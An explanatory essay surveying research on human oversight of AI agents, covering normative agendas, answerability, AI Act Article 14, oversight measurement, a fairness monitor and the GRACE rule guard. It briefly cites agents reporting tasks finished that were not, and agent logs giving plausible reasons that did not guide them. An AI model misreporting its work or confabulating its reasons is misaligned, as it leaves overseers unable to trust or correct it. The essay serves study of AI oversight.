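The agenda is open-ended because no one can write down every exception to its rules in advance. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited press requests, but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Much of the agenda comes from the principal's roles as supervisor, colleague and employee, and she may not notice a commitment until the agent violates it.

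For this reason the agenda develops in a cycle. In the specification phase she writes it, perhaps testing drafts on a simulated agent. In the runtime phase the agent works under it and calls her in when a trigger applies. In the inspection phase she reviews many of the agent's actions, with input from the people they affected, and then revises the agenda. She would notice the missing student meetings, for example, and realize that they were a priority she had never written down.

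Inspection is a review after the fact, which Baum and colleagues criticise as too late when used on its own. In their scheme, inspection is based on a written standard and leads to a better one, but the first group of students still misses its meetings. That may be tolerable for a calendar, but where a single mistake could be grave or irreversible, the simulated trials, boundaries and triggers would have to work the first time.

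The technology has to meet three demands. Articulability means the principal can express the agenda as reasons that can outweigh or cancel one another, and not only as fixed rules. Inspectability means she can compare the agent's conduct over time with the agenda. A million machine-readable justifications that nobody can read would not meet this demand. Modifiability means her revisions reach the agent reliably and soon, without a full retraining each time. The agenda is only a statement of intent unless it also binds the agent, through training and through technical containment inside and around the agent.

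Inspectability brings back a difficulty from 2022, which is that an agent's log may give plausible reasons that did not guide it. The principal will then correct the wrong thing. Baum and colleagues rely here on the claim that reasons can faithfully explain an AI system's outputs if the system responds to reasons robustly enough. Testing is needed to establish whether a particular agent does.

They argue that this kind of oversight is compatible with Article 14. Inspectability would help people monitor an agent, articulability would help them interpret it, and modifiability together with containment would help them override or stop it. Providers would have to build agents that allow all this, while the organisations using them would write and maintain the agendas. This could create a legal risk for users, because a user who "substantially" modifies a high-risk system takes on a provider's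 duties, and it is not yet clear whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

Suppose the research leader wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the results conscientiously, but the agent still exposed a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. On many accounts of responsibility, nobody would be responsible. Baum and colleagues think she still owes the people affected an answer, and they call this strict moral answerability. "Strict" comes from criminal law, where it describes offences that require no intention, recklessness or negligence.

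They argue that a supervisor's role gives her a duty to guard against certain harms to her students, just as a driver has a duty to guard against collisions. When she delegates work to an agent, she fulfils that duty by writing and maintaining the agenda. If harm occurs, the people affected can ask whether the agenda was adequate to her role, even if she had no control over the particular message.

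A neglected student may therefore demand an explanation. The supervisor can justify the refusals by showing that she had more urgent commitments. Or she can excuse herself by showing that, although the agenda should have protected students' requests, she could not reasonably have known that it didn't. If she can do neither, she may be open to blame. She might also show that the agent did not cause the harm, or that preventing it was not part of her role. Sometimes she may only be able to apologize.

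The underlying theory is Kiener's and is the central idea of his book *AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2025). He models it on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. The driver meets both conditions. If he shrugged off the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the parents. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner that when someone fails to achieve what a reason required, the reason persists and they should do the next best thing. A father who cannot take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver cannot undo the death, so the next best thing is to answer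 for his part in it.

The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and only if they had an opportunity in the situation to respond to the reasons against what they did. On this view, if the harm was unforeseeable and the supervisor has nothing to correct in her agenda, she has nothing to answer for. Kiener replies that people can have this opportunity either when they act or earlier, when they can take precautions against a type of harm. Taking precautions is already a way of responding to the reasons against that harm. The supervisor may have lacked the first opportunity, but she had the second every time she revised the agenda.

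The reply shows that she had a chance to act on the relevant reasons, but not quite that she is responsible for this particular harm. Shoemaker could accept that she owes the student an explanation but regard this as a new duty that arises after an accident. Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

If the supervisor did her part but the system failed to follow the agenda, Baum and colleagues also hold the provider answerable for that failure. This does not reduce her own responsibility, because they reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided among everyone involved. Kiener illustrates this with a car crash. Carol's software speeds the car up when fog seems to clear, and Dan has fitted tyres with poor grip. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, yet Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole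 crash. A smaller contribution may make the duty to answer less pressing, but it does not remove it.

This leads to the abundance of responsibility that Kiener sees instead of a gap. He considers it a real dilemma because nobody can question every engineer, tester and user, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Baum and colleagues call it a tractable governance problem. They do not work out who should have to answer first, and they leave compensation as a separate question.

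### What changed after 2022

The 2022 paper required someone to blame. In the newer one, a person must first give an answer and is blamed only if it fails. Herbert needed the system's reasons to decide responsibly, but the research leader in the newer paper gives her own reasons to the agent and later has to defend them to others.

The change is partly due to the kind of system. Herbert makes one decision at a time and can study each one. The research leader never sees most of what her agent does, so nobody could directly blame her for a particular refusal. In the 2022 paper's terms, she resembles the people behind a fully automated process, who can be blamed only for an earlier fault. One could consistently want a blameable decision-maker for hiring and an answerable principal for an agent.

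But the type of system cannot explain the whole move from blame to answerability, because Kiener's argument does not depend on agents. Herbert's role obliges him to guard against discrimination, so he would owe April an answer even if he had followed an unexplained recommendation in good faith. If owing her an answer is enough, the case for giving him the system's reasons is weaker than it seemed in 2022. If April also needs someone to blame, strict answerability leaves part of the responsibility gap open. Kiener holds that once a fair practice of answering exists, those who think blame is needed must explain what is still missing. The 2022 paper had already answered that the victim has a claim to resent someone.

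Baum and his new co-authors cite the 2022 paper among works on the responsibility gap but do not discuss this disagreement. Mantel, Schmidt and Speith did not take part in the later work, so it is not evidence that they have changed their minds.

### Objections and the case for waiting

Written agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. An organisation might produce them to satisfy a regulator while its agents carried on as before. Baum and colleagues cite *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) on the danger that a person's presence lends legitimacy to decisions she has not really controlled. They concede that their framework does not prevent this. It only makes the pretence easier to detect, for instance when an agenda contains rules but no reasons, or when nobody has examined the agent's conduct over time.

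Another objection concerns moral luck, the influence of chance on how people judge one another. The supervisor is now lucky or unlucky in whether her agenda covered the cases that arose. Baum and colleagues accept this, but hold that she is answerable either way and has an excuse if she could not reasonably have foreseen a gap in the agenda.

The burden on the principal may be the most serious practical problem. She has to read records, notice patterns and keep revising, although she delegated the work to save time. Her employer's rules may also restrict what she can write. Students need a recognised right to complain and the means to do so. Baum and colleagues treat these as preconditions that institutions must secure.

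Their account of responsibility also covers only a single human principal. They leave out cases where several people share oversight, agents negotiate with each other, or the principal is an institution. This is a considerable restriction because companies, hospitals and public authorities are the typical users of high-risk systems.

Baum and colleagues nevertheless conclude that organisations should wait to deploy high-risk agents if effective oversight requires the anticipatory kind and the technology cannot meet the three demands. They think that current agents probably fall short, citing tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Whether deployment would also break the law depends on the case, since Article 14 ties oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context. They do not consider an exception for agents that proved clearly safer than people, like the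 one for driverless cars in the 2022 paper. Such an exception would make their call to wait less strict.

### Who may set the norms

The research leader writes the agenda, but it affects her students, and the provider has already built its own norms into the agent. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that responsibility includes examining such norms together with the people they affect. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, asked what could justify giving those people a say.

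They compare "epistocratic" approaches, which leave the norms to experts, with democratic ones. Reasonable people disagree about what is right and even about whether there is a single right answer, so nobody can justify an AI system's norms simply by proving them correct. Democratic procedures are supposed to provide a political justification instead.

One argument for them is that they produce better results. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes almost certain to choose correctly as the number of voters grows, provided they judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Steingrüber and Baum reply that real voters rarely meet these conditions and that the theorem could also support a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and whether there is one is part of what people are uncertain about.

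They find an argument from coercion more promising. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developers consider that wrong. To make this an argument for democracy, its supporters must show that developers can coerce users in this way, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not avoid the problem by other means.

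Steingrüber and Baum raise difficulties for all four. A user who can easily switch to another assistant is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket, though that changes if one assistant becomes the standard way to shop. Experts might justify their choice with a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty. A democratic procedure rests on norms of its own, such as equal votes, which some people may reject, and everyone might agree only on norms too thin to regulate anything. Finally, experts could prevent coercion by ensuring that people can choose among differently aligned systems.

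They conclude that some uses will probably need a mixture of expert judgment and public participation, with safeguards against monopolies. For example, the public could name the relevant considerations and experts could add any that are missing.

Being able to choose among systems helps users more than other people affected by them. The research leader can replace her agent, but a student whose request the agent declined cannot, and April cannot choose the software that ranks her. The argument from coercion, as Steingrüber and Baum develop it, concerns users. People in the student's or April's position would need a say in the norms even if many systems competed.

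## Experiments, measurements and prototypes

The arguments about Herbert and the research leader depend on how people behave. An explanation makes Herbert responsible only if it lets him notice that something is wrong with April's ranking. Baum and his co-authors have done a little experimental work on such questions. They have also proposed ways to measure oversight and designed two systems to support it.

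### Experiments on explanations

Schlicker, Langer and colleagues, including Baum, ran an early experiment on the people a decision affects, reported in *What to expect from opening up ‘black boxes’?* (2021). They asked 209 healthcare professionals to imagine that a person or an automated system had denied their vacation request. Participants received no explanation, one based on equality (everyone gets the same) or one based on equity (people get what they are due). Each participant saw only one of the six combinations of decision-maker and explanation.

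Participants felt that the human decision-maker treated them better and gave them more of a say, but that the automated one was more consistent. A missing explanation made them feel less fairly informed only when a human had decided. They seem to have expected reasons from a manager but not from software. This suggests that it may not be possible to tell from applicants' complaints where explanations are missing, though it doesn't contradict the 2022 argument, in which the explanation goes to Herbert.

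Participants then took the decision-maker's role and could delegate the decision to an automated system. Those who delegated an unpleasant decision often placed the responsibility outside themselves. This fits the worry that software lets people avoid responsibility. But participants chose whether to delegate, so people who dislike responsibility may have delegated more often. The study also measured reactions to an imagined case, not the quality of anyone's decisions.

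The 2022 argument depends more on whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this by giving participants AI advice with or without an explanation in ordinary language. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations therefore improved people's reliance on the AI overall, but only because people followed correct advice more often. If Herbert behaved like these participants, an explanation would make him more likely to accept a sound ranking but would not protect April from a biased one.

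A meta-analysis of earlier studies is consistent with that experiment's result. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), information systems researcher Felix Haag found that people performed better with explained AI advice than with no support, but explanations added little to the benefit of the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the real benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself.

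According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, richer explanations can also increase over-reliance, even when the explanations are incorrect, perhaps because they lead people to look for evidence that fits the system's answer. Forming a judgment before seeing the system's advice, as Herbert does in the fuller version of his case, can reduce this over-reliance.

### What people do at work

In 2023 Deborah Baum, Kevin Baum and colleagues published a case study of the explanations people need in smart production, where AI helps run manufacturing. A case study can identify needs in one workplace, but it can't establish whether meeting those needs helps people make better decisions.

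For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use AI agents to write and change software. They found four kinds of oversight: configuring an agent before giving it a task, planning the work with it, watching it run and reviewing the results. The first two resemble the anticipatory oversight that Baum and his co-authors recommend, so at least some people already work this way without following a theory.

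Developers also took shortcuts, preferring efficient oversight to perfect oversight. For example, they treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which shares an author with the interview study, adds that they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A research leader checking her mail agent might similarly be tempted to read its summary of the week and skip the messages.

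Seventeen interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is or whether it prevents harm. Twelve of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The researchers had also looked for experienced, frequent users, so other people probably find oversight harder.

### Measuring an overseer's performance

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to measure an overseer's performance. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well she can tell flawed outputs from sound ones, from response bias, which is how readily she reports an error given the evidence she perceives. Counting the errors she catches is not a good measure, because she could catch all of them by flagging every output.

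In the standard model, each output seems more or less suspicious to the overseer, and she flags those that exceed her threshold. Flawed outputs seem more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations.

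In an invented example, an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are flawed. She flags 80 of the flawed outputs and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 10%. On a normal curve, these rates correspond to 0.84 and −1.28 standard deviations. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a sensitivity of about 2.1. Yet only 47% of her flags are right, because there are nine times as many sound outputs as flawed ones.

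Now suppose she becomes stricter about what counts as enough evidence, while her ability to tell the outputs apart stays the same:

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs flagged | 80 | about 68 |
| Flawed outputs missed | 20 | about 32 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 2.1 | about 2.1 |

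A larger share of her flags are now right, but she misses 12 more flawed outputs. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false alarm means someone rereads a file and a miss means April loses a job, the original threshold may be better. The reporting duty that might deter Herbert from overriding the system would raise his threshold in the same way.

The same calculation, applied to the overall percentages in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gives a sensitivity of roughly 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, if overriding advice counts as flagging it. Both are very low, and the study found no significant evidence that explanations helped people distinguish correct from incorrect advice.

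Unfairness is harder to measure than inaccuracy because, as Langer and colleagues point out, someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which flags are hits. A ranking might treat similar applicants alike and still select men and women at very different rates, so whether an overseer is right to flag it depends on the standard. Langer and colleagues' article is theoretical, but psychologists have begun to collect data on a related question. Marie Jakob and her co-authors describe *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) as a first step towards using signal detection to analyse how people judge discrimination.

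People also form an opinion of a system as a whole. In 2025 Schlicker, Baum and colleagues proposed the Trustworthiness Assessment Model (TrAM), in which people infer a system's trustworthiness from cues. Their accuracy depends on whether relevant cues are available and whether they notice them and use them well. One person's assessment can influence another's. The accreditation that Herbert relies on is one such cue.

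### Checklists or tests

Regulators will have to decide what counts as evidence of effective oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two approaches. One is a checklist, which an auditor could use to ask whether the overseer has been trained and told about over-reliance, and whether there is a stop button. This takes few resources, but a company could pass every check without having effective oversight. The overseer in the invented example would get the same checklist result at either threshold.

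The alternative is to watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This measures what the law is meant to achieve. But it takes time and expertise, the results may not apply to other workplaces, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing people where a checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, especially if auditors accept justifications a company thinks up afterwards.

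Training and a stop button may not be enough for human oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with the machine, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The paper also notes that until the high-risk duties apply, only contracts can settle whether a company's human safeguard is real.

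### A monitor for unfair scores

An overseer with hundreds of files needs to know where to look. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, designed a monitor that checks whether a system gives similar people similar scores. Their condition is:

D(P(a), P(b)) ≤ f(d(a, b))

Here *a* is an actual applicant, *b* is any other possible applicant, and P(a) and P(b) are the scores the system gives them. *d* measures how much the applicants' data differ, and *D* measures how much their scores differ. *f* sets the largest score gap that a given difference in data can justify. If any *b* breaks the condition, the system has treated *a* unfairly by this standard.

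In their hypothetical case, a university scores doctoral applicants by the rank of their last university, their grades and a test. One applicant, Alexa, gets a low score. The monitor creates an artificial applicant, Syntbad, who has the same grades and test result but attended the university ranked one place below hers.

As an invented example, suppose Alexa scores 48 out of 100 and Syntbad 63, and *f* allows a gap of 5 points for one place in the ranking. The actual gap is 15. The monitor's fairness score is the permitted gap minus the actual gap, or 5 − 15 = −10. Dividing this by the permitted gap gives −2, which means the gap is three times as large as allowed. If Syntbad had scored 51, the result would have been (5 − 3) / 5 = 0.4, which is within the limit.

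The overseer then investigates and, in the hypothetical case, finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, while this is not true of Syntbad's. The monitor shows her which file to question and gives her something to compare it with. It doesn't establish discrimination, because there could be a good reason for the gap.

To find Syntbad, the monitor repeatedly changes Alexa's data, runs the scoring system on each version and keeps the pair with the worst fairness score. It does not need access to the system's internals. Any violation it finds is a real violation of the chosen condition, but it may run out of time before finding others, so the absence of a flag does not prove that an applicant was treated fairly.

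Choosing suitable *d*, *D* and *f* is a larger difficulty, which Biewer and colleagues call an open research problem. If *f* is too permissive, a system could take a few points from applicants for every step down the ranking and never trigger a warning, even if the ranking itself disadvantages people of colour. The monitor also detects only unequal treatment of similar people, and only unfairness that the system itself introduces, so it would not detect that the university had asked for the wrong data.

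The admissions case is an illustration and did not involve real overseers. The underlying search method has had a more concrete test on diesel cars, where manufacturers had programmed emission controls to work properly only under official test conditions. The researchers used recorded drives to build a rough model of an Audi's emissions. They then searched for a way of driving that was close to the official test but much dirtier, and found one with predicted emissions of 182 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, compared with an estimated 86 on the official test. They left confirming this with a real car to future work.

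### An agent that follows reasons

The other prototype is meant to control what an AI agent does. It goes back to *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), in which Baum, Dargasz and colleagues describe an agent that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. The agent learns by reinforcement, receiving rewards for reaching its goal. People wander about and can fall into the water, and the agent can push someone off the bridge by crossing at the wrong moment.

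The agent has two rules. It must wait if a person is on the bridge, and it must rescue a person who is drowning. Both rules are defaults in the philosopher John Horty's sense, so each holds unless a conflicting rule with higher priority defeats it. A filter determines which rules apply and blocks any action that doesn't comply with them.

If someone is drowning and another person blocks the bridge, the agent cannot follow both rules. Without a priority between them, it picks one at random. If it waits, a "moral judge", who may be a human, tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent then gives the rescue rule priority over the waiting rule and will choose the rescue next time. Lisa Dargasz developed this approach further in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

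*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, including Baum, 2026) extended the idea to agents of almost any design, including language models. In GRACE, a moral module uses explicit rules to work out which types of action are permitted. The original agent chooses a specific action that serves its goal, and a guard blocks that action if it doesn't fit a permitted type.

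The demonstration is a hypothetical therapy assistant. It begins with a rule to protect private data and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the module permits only actions that protect it. The assistant cannot alert anyone effectively, so it does nothing.

A human adviser objects that the system should have reported the danger, because the harm was foreseeable. The module checks whether it already has such a rule, adds it if not, and ranks it above every rule that applied in the case, here only the privacy rule. Nobody has to retrain the underlying model. The correction remains visible, so other people can dispute it.

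Then the patient sends a similar message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The duty to report overrides privacy, as the adviser wanted, but it now conflicts with the patient's wish, and nobody has ranked the duty against that wish. The module therefore permits either reporting the danger or staying out of it, and the original agent decides. If the agent decides to call for help, the guard can still block a call to a number that does not belong to an emergency service.

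The example makes the logic easy to follow, but it also shows that in the most serious conflict, the choice goes back to the opaque model that GRACE is supposed to contain. The adviser can add the missing priority after a bad choice, but that may be too late for the patient. If the agent chooses well by luck, nothing prompts the adviser to add it. High-risk uses would need people to look for such conflicts in advance, and the trials on a simulated agent in Baum's later work on normative agendas are meant to find them.

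GRACE also uses a simpler notion of reasons than the 2022 paper. A priority records which rule wins but not by how much, so a slight risk and a grave one may count equally once both qualify as foreseeable harm. GRACE partly avoids the problem of made-up reasons, because the rules determine what the agent may do, provided that the guard works and the module interprets the situation correctly. However, the rules do not explain why the agent chose one permitted action over another.

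Jahn and colleagues report two early implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, which they regard as evidence that the approach is feasible. They have not yet evaluated the full design, but they plan to measure how much it reduces performance, how reliably agents follow the rules and how well real overseers can give moral advice. The 2024 paper assumed that criticising an action and giving a reason "comes naturally to humans". This is plausible when the case involves a drowning person, but less so when an overseer has to judge a week of declined meetings.

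### Have reasons been shown to improve decisions?

The experiments suggest that explanations help people accept good advice, but there is little sign that they help people reject bad advice, so they do not show the kind of help the 2022 argument needs. They do not count directly against GRACE, where the person gives reasons to the system. They also do not settle the value of the fairness monitor, which gives the overseer a comparison and leaves her to find the reason. A comparison may be less persuasive than a fluent explanation, and so less likely to make her agree too easily. But she might also become less careful whenever the monitor gives no warning, and nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

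No published experiment seems to have tested reason explanations of the kind the 2022 paper recommends, so it is fair to object that the experiments used the wrong explanations. But Haag found that the type of explanation made no significant difference, which gives little reason to expect better results from reason explanations.

They could also say that the argument is about responsibility, not accuracy. Herbert only has to be in a position to know that he may be discriminating, even if he fails to notice. But if most careful managers would miss the bias even with the explanation in front of them, it is doubtful that he was in a position to know, and blaming him starts to look unfair.

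To test this fairly directly, researchers could give personnel managers rankings, some deliberately biased, with either no explanation, a comparison with a similar applicant or a full account of the system's reasons. They would compare both the managers' sensitivity and the number of rankings they rejected. If full reasons only made managers more suspicious of every ranking, the managers would reject more biased rankings but be no better at telling them from unbiased ones.
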